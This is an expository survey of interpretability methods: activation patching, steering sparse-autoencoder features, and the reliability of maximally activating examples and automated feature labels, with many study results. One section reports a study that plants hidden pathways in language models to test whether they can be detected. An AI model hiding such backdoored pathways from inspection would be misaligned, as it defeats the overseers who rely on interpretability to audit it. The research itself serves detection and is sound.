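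### A patch through a dormant pathway

Patching can also produce exactly the expected answer by a route that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network of three hidden units that copies its input x to its output y:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x; y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

Unit h₁ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. Unit h₂ can affect the output but is 0 for every input. Only h₃ seems to carry the signal. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, only along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, so the patch works perfectly without changing h₃. The difference in h₁ between the two inputs determined how far the patch moved the hidden state along that direction, and this movement activated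 h₂.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences in which two people, say Mary and John, go to a shop and John then gives something to someone. The right answer is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Earlier work had found that some attention heads pass on the position of the repeated name, and that later heads use this to copy the other name. It had found no significant contribution from the feed-forward block in layer 8, which lies between these two groups of heads. Makelov and colleagues searched that block with distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that trains a direction so that patching along it produces a desired answer. For comparison, they searched the residual stream, the main vector to which every layer adds its output.

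| Patched part | Reduction in preference for the right name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, minus its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, minus its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A reduction above 100% means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average. The direction in the block lost most of its effect when the part that later weights ignore was removed, even though that part had no effect by itself. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the direction worked by activating a dormant pathway. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in the same test, and they accept it as a faithful representation of name order.

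Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this test can reject a correct answer. They apply it to h₃ in the three-unit network. Part of the h₃ direction is also disconnected, because some joint changes to h₂ and h₃ cancel out. Patching only the rest of the direction moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5.

That figure depends on not rescaling the remaining part to unit length. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the result worse, but here patching along the rescaled direction gives 0 + 2·1.6 + 1.8 = 5, the full effect. The misleading direction also gives 5 when rescaled, because in a network with one output the connected part of every direction lies along the same line. The test cannot distinguish the two directions in this network, with or without rescaling. It can be more informative in GPT-2,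 where the block writes 768 numbers to the residual stream.

The two groups also disagree about the 4.2%, which describes the same patch as the 46.7%. Wu and colleagues read it as a failure to find anything, since GPT-2 solves 91.6% of these problems and their own searches often flip around 85% of answers. Makelov and colleagues prefer the 46.7%, because several components usually share a signal, and three components that each removed half the preference would together reliably change the answer.

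Wu and colleagues' more fundamental objection is to the word "illusion". They regard such directions as facts about distributed representations that a good method should discover. That seems right if the question is whether the direction can control the output. But the −8% for the whole block is evidence that GPT-2 doesn't normally rely on the block for name order.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how part of a state can have a larger effect than the whole. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of patching everything. In the three-unit network the sum is exact. Patching from 5 into 1 changes the output by 4 along h₁ + h₂, by −4 along h₁ − h₂, and by 4 along h₃, for a total of 4, the same as patching the whole state. A search for large effects can select a part with a positive effect and leave out the part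 that would have cancelled it. By the same arithmetic, the rest of GPT-2's feed-forward block must have contributed about −55% to offset the learned direction's 46.7%.

In a test with film reviews, patching one direction learned by DAS changed the answer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, three times as much as replacing the entire input did. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, so that it aimed to match the effect of replacing the input instead of rewarding ever larger effects. They conclude that a larger effect from a learned patch is not, by itself, stronger evidence.

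### States the network never reaches by itself

The dormant pathway is one example of a wider problem. Mixing parts of two ordinary states can create one that no ordinary input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give the example of activations that fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. They found such departures in practice with three common methods, including DAS and replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. A departure is harmful if it activates a hidden pathway, but harmless to many claims if it doesn't affect what later layers compute.

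In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models to find out whether anyone can detect the harmful cases. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models' normal answers did not change. Liu and Chen reran each intervention with the pathway switched off to see which successes had depended on it.

Measuring how far an altered activation lies from ordinary ones did not identify these cases. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway often produced activations closer to ordinary ones than genuine successes did. A better test restricted each later neuron to the range it covers in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the decision remained. This worked well when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but was much less reliable when each neuron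 stayed in range and only the combination was unusual.

When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models whose planted pathways pushed neurons out of range, between 81% and 100% of its successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on those pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on out-of-range neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes on one grammar task depended on such neurons when the search had to avoid the genuine direction. Hidden pathways therefore look uncommon in ordinary patching on the older models, though this check would miss unusual combinations of in-range activations.

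### Steering at more than one strength

Steering can have different kinds of effects at different strengths. A common practice is to label a feature from the texts that activate it most, then check the label by steering that feature at one strength. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) treats this check as one cell in a grid. The columns are values of the steering coefficient, and the rows are three conditions: steering one feature alone, steering several features together, and steering in a random direction that distorts the activations to a similar degree.

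One feature in Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, was most active when the model disclaimed having thoughts or emotions, so it was labeled "AI self-disclaimer". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered the feature while asking the model eight questions, such as "Are you sentient?", and collected twelve answers to each question at each steering strength.

| Coefficient | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
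| Answers containing a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

The average length of the activation vector at this layer was about 1,577. If the feature simply promoted disclaimers, adding more of it should not have removed them. At +500 the model adopted the voice of a contemplative philosopher and described itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". At +1000 the text in this voice began to repeat itself. The text was already damaged at +500, where only 12 of the 96 answers met a standard for varied, unrepetitive wording, compared with 89 of 96 without steering.

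The result was more coherent in Gemma-2-2B. Steering a feature with a similar label at −200 raised the share of answers in a collective "we" voice from 5.6% to 100%, and 88.9% met the wording standard. But 61.1% still contained a disclaimer, down from 97.2%. A screen of 50 features in Qwen found no further coherent switches. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen do not estimate how common such switches are, because Qwen's text had mostly become incoherent at the strengths that changed its voice.

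Their second experiment steered three Qwen features together: the disclaimer feature, one labelled "philosophy of mind" and one labelled "wonder/cosmos". Suppressing any one of them at −500 left a soup recipe, an explanation of car engines and instructions for changing a tyre intact. Suppressing all three at −500 could leave the form of a recipe with nonsense where the content should be, under titles such as "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the features are individually dispensable but jointly necessary for meaningful content. They counted answers with a strict detector for meaningless placeholder codes:

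| Intervention | Answers flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All three features at −500 | 7 of 72 | 9.7% |
| Philosophy feature alone, similar distortion | 1 of 90 | 1.1% |
| 50 random directions, similar distortion | 6 of 2,400 | 0.25% |
| Five other sets of three features at −500 | 0 of 360 | 0% |

The comparison with random directions is convincing because the 95% confidence interval for the three features runs from 4.8% to 18.7%, while the one for random directions ends at 0.54%. So the size of the distortion does not explain this kind of damage. The other sets of three all produced more looping or otherwise broken text than the original three did, but none produced the placeholders.

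The evidence for joint necessity is weaker. Three features at −500 give a combined push of about 955, almost twice the push from one feature at −500. A fairer comparison is with the philosophy feature alone at −1000, where the confidence intervals overlap. In Llama-3.1-8B, suppressing one feature at matched strength did damage similar to suppressing three. The method also subtracts a fixed vector at every token, even where the features were inactive, which is different from removing the features and so cannot establish that the model needs them. The results do show that steering a single feature at one strength can miss effects that several features have together.

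### Effects in different contexts

A feature's effect can also vary from one text to another at the same strength. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured this by removing the same feature in many contexts, a method they call Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis. They studied Gemma-2-2B with autoencoders of about 65,000 features. For each context c in which a feature is active, they

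1. rebuild the layer's activations from the autoencoder's features, run the rest of the model, and record the logits of all possible next tokens;
2. do the same with the feature set to zero;
3. subtract the first set of logits from the second.

The result, Δ(c), measures how removing the feature changes every logit in that context. Both runs use the reconstruction, so the comparison does not include the effect of replacing real activations with reconstructed ones. The researchers compute Δ(c) for up to 64 contexts, then use the average cosine similarity between pairs to check whether these vectors all point in roughly the same direction. If they do not, the researchers test for other patterns, such as variation within a few dimensions.

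The study compared "value-like" features, which help determine a fact such as a city's country, with "pointer-like" features, which are active throughout tasks that copy or look up something in the prompt. The table covers three types of autoencoder, which differ mainly in how they keep most features inactive. It leaves out value-like features with fewer than eight usable contexts.

| Features | Number | One consistent direction | Share |
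|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-like, all three types | 239 | 3 | 1.3% |
| Value-like, ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 0.06% |
| Value-like, TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 1.2% |
| Value-like, Matryoshka Batch TopK | 1,750 | 6 | 0.3% |

The effects of many other value-like features had some simpler structure, usually spread over several dimensions: 14.0%, 36.3% and 30.3% for the three types in the order of the table. Most features in both groups fitted no clear pattern. (The 239 include some features more than once, because they recurred in several tasks.)

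Features with inconsistent effects can still be important. In a task where the model had to find a cue word and give its label, ablating nine pointer-like features together reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating equally active sets of other features left it at 93.6% on average. A feature can also have a fixed role even though its effects vary. One that helps to copy an earlier word should raise the logit of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, because the same operation changes different logits depending on the prompt. Even an accurate list of the words it promotes would be a poor description of its role.

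### Several mechanisms can fit the same interventions

Even perfect knowledge of a component's effects can leave its role undecided. The three-unit network, for example, can be described in two ways. In terms of its units, it has a disconnected part, a dormant part, and a part that carries the signal. In terms of the directions h₁ + h₂, h₁ − h₂ and h₃, it computes y = x − x + x, and either positive term could carry the signal while the other cancels with −x. No intervention on the hidden layer can decide between these descriptions, because both predict the same output for every state of the layer. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in this network, but argue that it is less so in a real one, where the alternative description would have to mix activations from different components.

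*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports the same kind of ambiguity in experiments that tried two strategies. One strategy first finds a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour, and then interprets it. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. The other strategy starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for activations that match its variables under intervention. Here, several algorithms could match the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it.

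Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of explanations that the available tests cannot tell apart. They compare such explanations to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. On this view, an intervention study identifies a class of explanations, which a new kind of intervention may divide further.

### Predictions that separate rival roles

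Hu and colleagues recommend designing interventions to distinguish between the rival explanations. A researcher should state the operation that a component is thought to perform, then predict where and when an intervention will have an effect, which later quantities will change, and which will stay roughly the same.

Their example comes from a part of the mouse motor cortex where activity on both sides of the brain predicts the animal's next movement. Each side might sustain its own activity, both might hold redundant copies, or the two sides might depend on each other. Li and colleagues (2016) briefly silenced one side, and its activity pattern quickly recovered afterwards. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay before the movement. Silencing only one side would not have shown whether that side could restore its own activity. Together, the two results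 suggest that the sides are partly redundant and that each can restore the other.

The same approach could separate the three roles that the legal feature might have, all of which predict that ablating it will damage contracts:

- If it directly raises the probability of words like "hereinafter", ablating it should still lower that probability when the researcher holds all later components at their original values.
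- If it marks passages as formal, adding it to a recipe should make the recipe formal without adding legal terms.
- If it helps an attention head to find a party named in an earlier clause, ablating it should change where that head attends, and should do little damage in passages that do not refer back to a party.

Makelov and colleagues used a prediction of this kind in GPT-2. If later heads use name order to decide which name to copy, the direction that most shifts their attention between the two names should control the answer. They calculated that direction from the heads' attention scores, without training it to change answers. Patching along it flipped 45.1% of answers, compared with 4.2% for the trained direction in the feed-forward block. This result supports the direction's proposed role because the prediction specified which heads would use the information and how.

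Such tests can eliminate only the explanations that someone has thought of, and only where those explanations predict different results. The results also apply only to the inputs and steering strengths tested. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* raises the question of whether an explanation needs to be unique, and the answer depends on its use. Someone who wants a network to write less legal boilerplate can use any explanation that correctly predicts how steering affects contracts. A safety monitor also has to work on unfamiliar inputs, where two explanations that make the same predictions for every contract may make different ones.

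## What do maximally activating examples show?

Before anyone can test whether a feature marks passages as formal, someone has to suggest that it does. Such suggestions usually come from maximally activating examples, the inputs in a dataset on which a component is most active. The usual procedure involves no intervention:

1. Run the network on a large dataset and record the component's activation on every input.
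2. Rank the inputs by activation.
3. Read the top few, with the most active words or regions highlighted.
4. Name what they have in common, or have a language model name it.

According to *Circuit Insights* (2025), earlier work suggests that reading more than five to ten top examples adds little.

### What the top examples estimate

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, worked out what people measure when they check a label against the top examples:

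P(concept | very active) ≈ very active inputs that contain the concept ÷ all very active inputs

The share of top examples that contain a concept resembles the posterior in Poldrack's formula, except that only very high activation counts as "active". The prior is the concept's frequency in the dataset. If half the dataset is legal text, about half of the top examples will be legal text even for a component whose activation doesn't depend on whether the text is legal, so the share means little unless it is compared with the share among the other inputs.

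Oikarinen and colleagues give an example with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A "pet" neuron is active on the dogs and the cat.

| Label | Active pictures that fit the label | Fitting pictures that activate the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% |
| Cat | 33% | 100% |
| Pet | 100% | 100% |
| Animal | 100% | 50% |

Top examples supply the data for only the first column, where "animal" does as well as "pet". The label "animal" could not have failed there, because it fits every picture in the dataset.

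Ranking inputs by activation produces a top ten even when the component has no preference among them. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) therefore compares each top-ranked image's activation with the neuron's median activation. A top activation that is not far above the median is a sign that the neuron lacks a clear preference.

### One neuron, several meanings

The best-known warning about this method is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021). BERT is an early language model that represents a sentence as a vector of 768 numbers. Bolukbasi and colleagues treated each number in its final layer as a neuron and ran the model on 624,712 sentences from four sources: questions on the website Quora, two collections of Wikipedia text, and novels.

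Annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the sentences that most activated a neuron, those furthest along a random direction in the same space, or sentences drawn at random. The annotators knew the source of the sentences, but not whether a set was a top ten or a random draw. Two people judged each set.

| Sentences shown | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
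|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The low figure for random sentences means that the annotators were not seeing patterns everywhere. But they found patterns for arbitrary directions about as often as for neurons. By the same calculation as for Broca's area, finding a pattern multiplies the odds that a direction is one of the network's neurons, rather than an arbitrary one, by about 0.98. A clear pattern in a direction's top ten examples is therefore no evidence that the network uses that direction as a unit.

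The patterns also changed with the source. On Quora, neuron 221 was most active on questions about the meaning of songs. On one of the Wikipedia collections, its top sentences began with dates and described historical events. In the novels, its top sentences described characters taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to two properties of the space. Each source occupies its own region, and nearby sentences tend to have similar meanings. Ranking towns by latitude has a similar effect. Italy's northernmost towns are in the Alps, and many of their inhabitants speak German, while Norway's northernmost towns are Arctic fishing ports. Each list has an obvious theme that latitude does not measure.

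Unusual sentences added to the problem. The 1% of Quora questions furthest from the rest took up 48% of top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared in the top ten for 56 neurons. Removing the most distant 10% of questions did not eliminate the illusion.

Some neurons did have a consistent relation to particular words. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into five bands by activation and counted the words in each. For 1.6% of neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more common, or steadily rarer, from the lowest band to the highest in all four sources. If the order of the bands were random and the sources independent, this would happen about once in 100 million pairs. They found these relations by using the whole range of activation. Someone reading only the ten most activating sentences could easily have missed them, because every sentence contains several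 concepts.

BERT's neurons are harder to interpret than the features that researchers now study. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) found that randomly sampled sparse autoencoder features in Claude 3 Sonnet were significantly more interpretable and more specific than randomly sampled neurons. That makes a feature's top ten examples more trustworthy, but both of Bolukbasi's problems have modern counterparts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. The choice of text matters too. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored descriptions of autoencoder features on four corpora. On each of four measures, stable differences between features accounted for at most 41% of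 the variation in scores. Some of the remaining variation may come from features that are specific to one kind of text, but scores were also inconsistent between two corpora of general web text.

### Weaker activations

Even within one dataset, the top examples may not resemble the rest of what activates a feature. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a feature that activated most strongly on text about nuclear weapons and more weakly on text about international conflict in general. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) generated images that activated one visual feature to different degrees. Images at low activation showed green surfaces and line markings like those of a sports court, while those at high activation always contained a tennis ball and had more varied surroundings.

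Whether a label should cover the weaker activations depends on how the label will be used. A feature adds its direction to the layer in proportion to its activation, so each weak activation contributes little, but there may be many of them. A monitor with a low threshold would respond to all of them.

Checking a label against more top examples cannot show whether it fits the rest of the neuron's range. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that, for neurons that respond to text, descriptions written from top samples were more accurate (0.240) than descriptions written from random samples (0.149). But it scored both sets of descriptions on samples from the same top 20, so the comparison leaves out nearly all of the neuron's range.

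Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, tested neuron labels across the whole range of activations. They labelled 100 random neurons from each of two image classifiers with each of five automatic methods, then paid people to mark which images fitted each label. They drew the images from the full dataset, showed the most informative ones more often, and corrected for this in the analysis. This design cost $0.72 per label, whereas having three people rate every image would have cost about $600.

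The study scored each method by the correlation between the raters' marks and the neuron's activations. The best method averaged 0.19, and the others averaged between 0.12 and 0.16. Only the best method fitted its labels to the entire range of activation, but the methods differed in other ways too, so the study does not isolate the effect of using the whole range. Two methods built on large language models did no better than simpler ones. The researchers suggest this was partly because those two looked only at highly activating images and wrote labels that were too specific.

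All these correlations are low. A correlation of 0.19 means the label accounts for less than 4% of the variation in the neuron's activity. The raters were wrong about 13% of the time in a pilot, and such errors must have lowered the figure. Also, a short label may never fit a neuron that responds to several unrelated things.

### Neurons that respond to absence

Top examples can also hide half of what a neuron responds to. Suppose a neuron computes

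z = p − q

where p is high when a picture shows parts of a Border Collie and q is high when it shows parts of a Leonberger, another large dog. The neuron is most active on collies with no Leonberger in sight, but most photographs of collies have no Leonberger in them anyway. Someone reading the top images would write "Border Collie" and miss q altogether.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. To find out how common this is, they took the 100 images that most activated each channel in the last main layer of several image classifiers, and pasted a small patch into a corner of each image. In VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch, and 0.94 with a patch chosen because it activated the channel least. In ResNet-50,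 the corresponding averages were 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03. The random patches show that covering a corner explains only a little of the drop. In the examples they show, the suppressing patches often came from closely related classes.

Maximally activating examples don't show which inputs suppress a neuron. One remedy is to look at the least activating inputs as well. This requires the values before ReLU, because ReLU can output zero both for inputs that strongly suppress the neuron and for inputs that barely affect it. Sparse autoencoder features, which are zero on nearly every input, also require the values before the activation function.

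Overlooking a network's use of absent features can have practical consequences. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures of skin lesions in which every benign lesion had a coloured patch beside it and no malignant one did. A standard correction trained the network not to treat the patch as a sign of a benign lesion, but the network still used the absence of a patch as a sign of malignancy. It recognised 88% of malignant lesions without patches, but only 17% when the researchers added patches to the pictures. A correction aimed at both presence and absence raised the second figure to 43%.

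Inputs that do not activate a feature can still help people identify it, which can distort experiments. In a common test, participants see a feature's most and least activating images, then choose which of two new images activates it strongly. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the most activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which should have reduced performance to the chance level of 50%. Participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for one network and 53.6% for another, apparently by working out what the feature did not respond to. Some of the success that earlier studies credited to the most activating images may have come from the least activating ones.

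### Inputs made to excite a component

A dataset contains only some of the inputs that could activate a component, but researchers can also construct inputs that activate it strongly. In image networks, feature visualisation starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase a unit's activation. The resulting images often contain recognisable parts of objects, and researchers have widely used them as pictures of what the unit detects.

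Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that the visualisation of a unit can have nothing to do with the unit's normal behaviour. They added a small circuit to an image classifier, including a detector that tells natural photographs from artificial visualisations. One unit in the circuit responded to feathers in photographs but to doughnuts during visualisation, so the method produced a picture of a doughnut. When they did this to the whole last layer, accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

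Nobody expects an ordinary network to contain such a circuit, so they also tested an unmodified one, Inception-V1. They visualised the output unit for each class and compared the activity this image caused in earlier layers with the activity caused by photographs of the class. Through the first two thirds of the network, activity from the visualisation matched activity from the class's photographs about as poorly as activity from photographs of other classes did. The match improved only in the last third. The visualisations therefore reached the right output largely through different units than the photographs did, much as some patches in GPT-2 produced the right answer through a dormant pathway.

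Geirhos and colleagues argue mathematically that knowing where a function is highest and lowest, and its values there, does not determine its value anywhere else. Without further assumptions, no method of reading a visualisation can guarantee a better prediction for a new input than the midpoint between the highest and lowest values. They prove that this holds even for some simple classes of function. This is a worst-case result, and trained networks may be much more predictable. But the same reasoning applies to the dataset examples that activate a unit most, because they also show a function near its maximum. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore a network and not to confirm a claim about it.

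De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) did something similar with text in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*. They trained a language model to write passages that activate a chosen direction in another model. Anyone can check a passage by running it through the second model and measuring the activation. The passages are fluent, unlike the strange images of feature visualisation, but the model may still not process them in the usual way.

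One study tested 512 sparse autoencoder features, with eight passages for each. At least one passage activated the feature in 89% of cases. In about 30%, a passage activated it more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 million tokens, so a feature's strongest activation in even a large corpus can be well below its maximum.

Descriptions based on the generated passages correctly accepted only 38% of new corpus passages that activated the feature, compared with 71% for descriptions based on corpus examples, even though the generated passages activated the feature more strongly. De Schamphelaere and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety among the generated passages, since the training rewarded the single strongest passage.

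### Changing the input and changing the component

Writing a new passage or pasting a patch into a photograph is an intervention on the network's input. It provides evidence about how the input x affects a component's activation h, written P(h | do(x)) in Pearl's notation. Ablation, activation patching and steering intervene on the component itself, so they provide evidence about how its activation affects the output y, written P(y | do(h)).

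Changing the input cannot replace intervening on a unit, as the earlier network shows. In that network, units a and b both copied u, but only b affected the output. Changing the input from a contract to a recipe changes u, and therefore changes a, b and the output together, so a will look as important as b however many inputs a researcher tries.

Conversely, if steering the legal feature makes a recipe sound like a contract, the researcher has learned what the feature promotes, but not what normally activates it. Measuring the feature's activation on a contract rewritten without numbered clauses and on a recipe with them would help show whether it responds to legal content or formatting.

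Shi and colleagues grade claims about features similarly, and give the highest grades only to claims backed by intervening on the feature and measuring the resulting behaviour.

### The case for reading top examples

The method's main advantage is that it takes much less compute than ablation. One pass over a dataset records the activations of every component, whereas ablating 65,000 features one at a time takes a separate run for each feature on every text.

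Activations can also refute a label without any intervention. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that a public database had labelled as web development instructions. Texts written from that label did not activate the feature, but texts about the programming language Dart activated it strongly, so the label was too broad. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) examined five features labelled as different aspects of coffee. None of them was clearly more active on a list of phrases for its own aspect than on the lists for the other aspects.

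Researchers can correct several of these faults by sampling beyond the top examples. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) uses 40 examples from different levels of activation to describe each feature. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines up to ten top examples with five from each quarter of the feature's non-zero range. It then tests the description on other texts, including some where the feature is inactive but a similar one is active. These near misses are a harder test than random text because they can show that the description fits a whole family of features.

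Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) address the choice of dataset in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* by repeatedly resampling the dataset, choosing a label each time, and reporting the set of labels that result. They also prove that, with enough inputs, the label that best fits the sample will be close to the best available one. The guarantee covers only new inputs from the same source. If they had resampled Quora alone, they might have labeled neuron 221 as being about songs every time, so Bolukbasi and colleagues' advice to test an interpretation on several datasets still applies.

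## Do automated feature labels predict what features do?

A large autoencoder has millions of features, too many for people to read the top examples of each. Researchers instead have language models read the examples and write an automated feature label, a short description such as "legal terms in contracts". Most systems write the label from records of when the feature was active and test it against more records of the same kind. People then use the labels to choose which features to steer, ablate or edit. This is a reverse inference, because it assumes that a description of what activates a feature also predicts what the feature does.

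### How language models write and score labels

The usual procedure goes back to Bills and colleagues (2023), who used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller language model. It has four steps:

1. Run the network on a large body of text and collect the excerpts on which the neuron is most active.
2. Show these excerpts to GPT-4, with the neuron's activation on each token, and ask for a short label.
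3. Give GPT-4 the label and ten excerpts without activations, five chosen for high activation and five at random, and ask it to predict the activations.
4. Score the label by the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* adapts the procedure to sparse autoencoders. Their features are inactive on nearly all text, so the paper argues that a good label should above all separate text that activates a feature from text that doesn't. In the "detection" test, a language model reads the label and judges which excerpts activate the feature. In the "fuzzing" test, it sees excerpts with certain words marked and judges whether those words activate the feature. A label that names the right word but the wrong context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

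These scores agree fairly well with human judgement. When people rated 81 labels against 700 excerpts, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with the older prediction score and 0.59 with detection scores.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* uses a simpler test, in which Claude 3 Opus rates how well a label fits the activating text, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). The paper presents these ratings as evidence of specificity, meaning that the concept is reliably present when the feature is active. It separately claims that changing the feature changes the model's behaviour in a matching way, a claim that needs its own experiments.

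### The same score for different effects

Components with identical activations can have different effects, as in the network of three equations, and a label's score does not distinguish them. In an invented example, features A and B have identical activations, and a language model has labelled both "legal terms". The last two columns show how many percentage points the probability that the next word is a legal term falls when a researcher ablates each feature.

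| Word | Activation of A and B | Activation predicted from the label | Fall after ablating A | Fall after ablating B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensee | 9 | 9 | 30 | 0 |
| plaintiff | 8 | 7 | 25 | 0 |
| indemnify | 6 | 8 | 20 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| soup | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| engine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation between actual and predicted activations is 0.97, so the label gets an excellent score for both features. The score doesn't depend on the numbers in the last two columns. Ablating A would make the model write less legal boilerplate, but ablating B would have no effect on how much it writes.

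The score can also miss mistakes about inputs. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, give the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". The mistake lowers the score only if "2001" turns up among the five random excerpts. If a fraction q of all excerpts contain it, the probability of that is

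1 − (1 − q)⁵ ≈ 5q

If "2001" appears in one excerpt in a thousand, the test would miss the mistake about 99.5% of the time, even though half of what the label covers is wrong.

### Testing the best GPT-4 labels

Huang and colleagues tested the labels of Bills and colleagues in two ways, which they call the observational mode and the intervention mode. For the observational mode, they randomly chose 300 neurons from the top 0.6%, the roughly 1,700 whose labels had scored at least 0.8. They took each label to mean that the neuron is active on all text that fits the label and on no other text. To test this, they had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that fit the label, and they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron.

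On average, 64% of the texts that fitted a neuron's label activated the neuron, and 50% of the texts that activated it fitted the label. A neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". One labelled as responding to the names of mathematicians, scientists and artists was active on "Einstein" but not on "Stephen Hawking". The labels were far better than randomly reassigned ones. Their average F1 score, which combines the two percentages, was 0.56, compared with 0.00 for the reassigned labels. The original GPT-4 score did not identify the better labels within this group, since its correlation with the F1 score was −0.1. But all 300 labels had scored at least 0.8, and a correlation is hard to detect when scores vary so little.

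The intervention mode used tasks whose answers depend on the concept in the label. Given "The year after 2023 is", a model should answer 2024. If a neuron carries the year, then giving it the activation it has on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. This is an interchange intervention, as in the addition example earlier. Huang and colleagues set up such tasks for numbers, verbs, expressions of time and places, which between them covered 27% of all the labels. They patched groups of neurons, from the top 1% to all the neurons in a layer, and counted how often the answer changed as predicted. They chose the groups in three ways:

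- by GPT-4's labels and their scores
- at random
- by how closely each neuron's activation followed the relevant words in the test sentences

Choosing neurons by their labels worked about as well as choosing them at random, except for numbers, where the labels did somewhat better. Choosing by measured activation worked far better on every task, and in the first layer the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the causal effect.

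This result counts against the labels but not against reverse inference in general, because the most successful method also used only recorded activations. That method had the advantage of measuring them on the test sentences. A label summarises a neuron's activity on other text in a phrase, and the summary apparently left out the useful information. Huang and colleagues also found no task on which patching a single neuron changed the behaviour, so part of the problem may be the choice of neurons as units. Later studies of labels therefore mostly use autoencoder features.

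### Features that are easier to describe by their effects

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* also introduces a score for labels that describe effects. A researcher has the model write some text normally and some while steering the feature. A second language model then estimates how likely the label is, given each text:

intervention score = average of [log P(label | steered text) − log P(label | normal text)]

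The score is high if the steered text makes the label much easier to guess. Steering any feature strongly enough can force the model to repeat one word, which makes the feature's effect easy to describe. The study therefore compares features only at equal steering strength, measured by how much steering shifts the model's probabilities for the next token.

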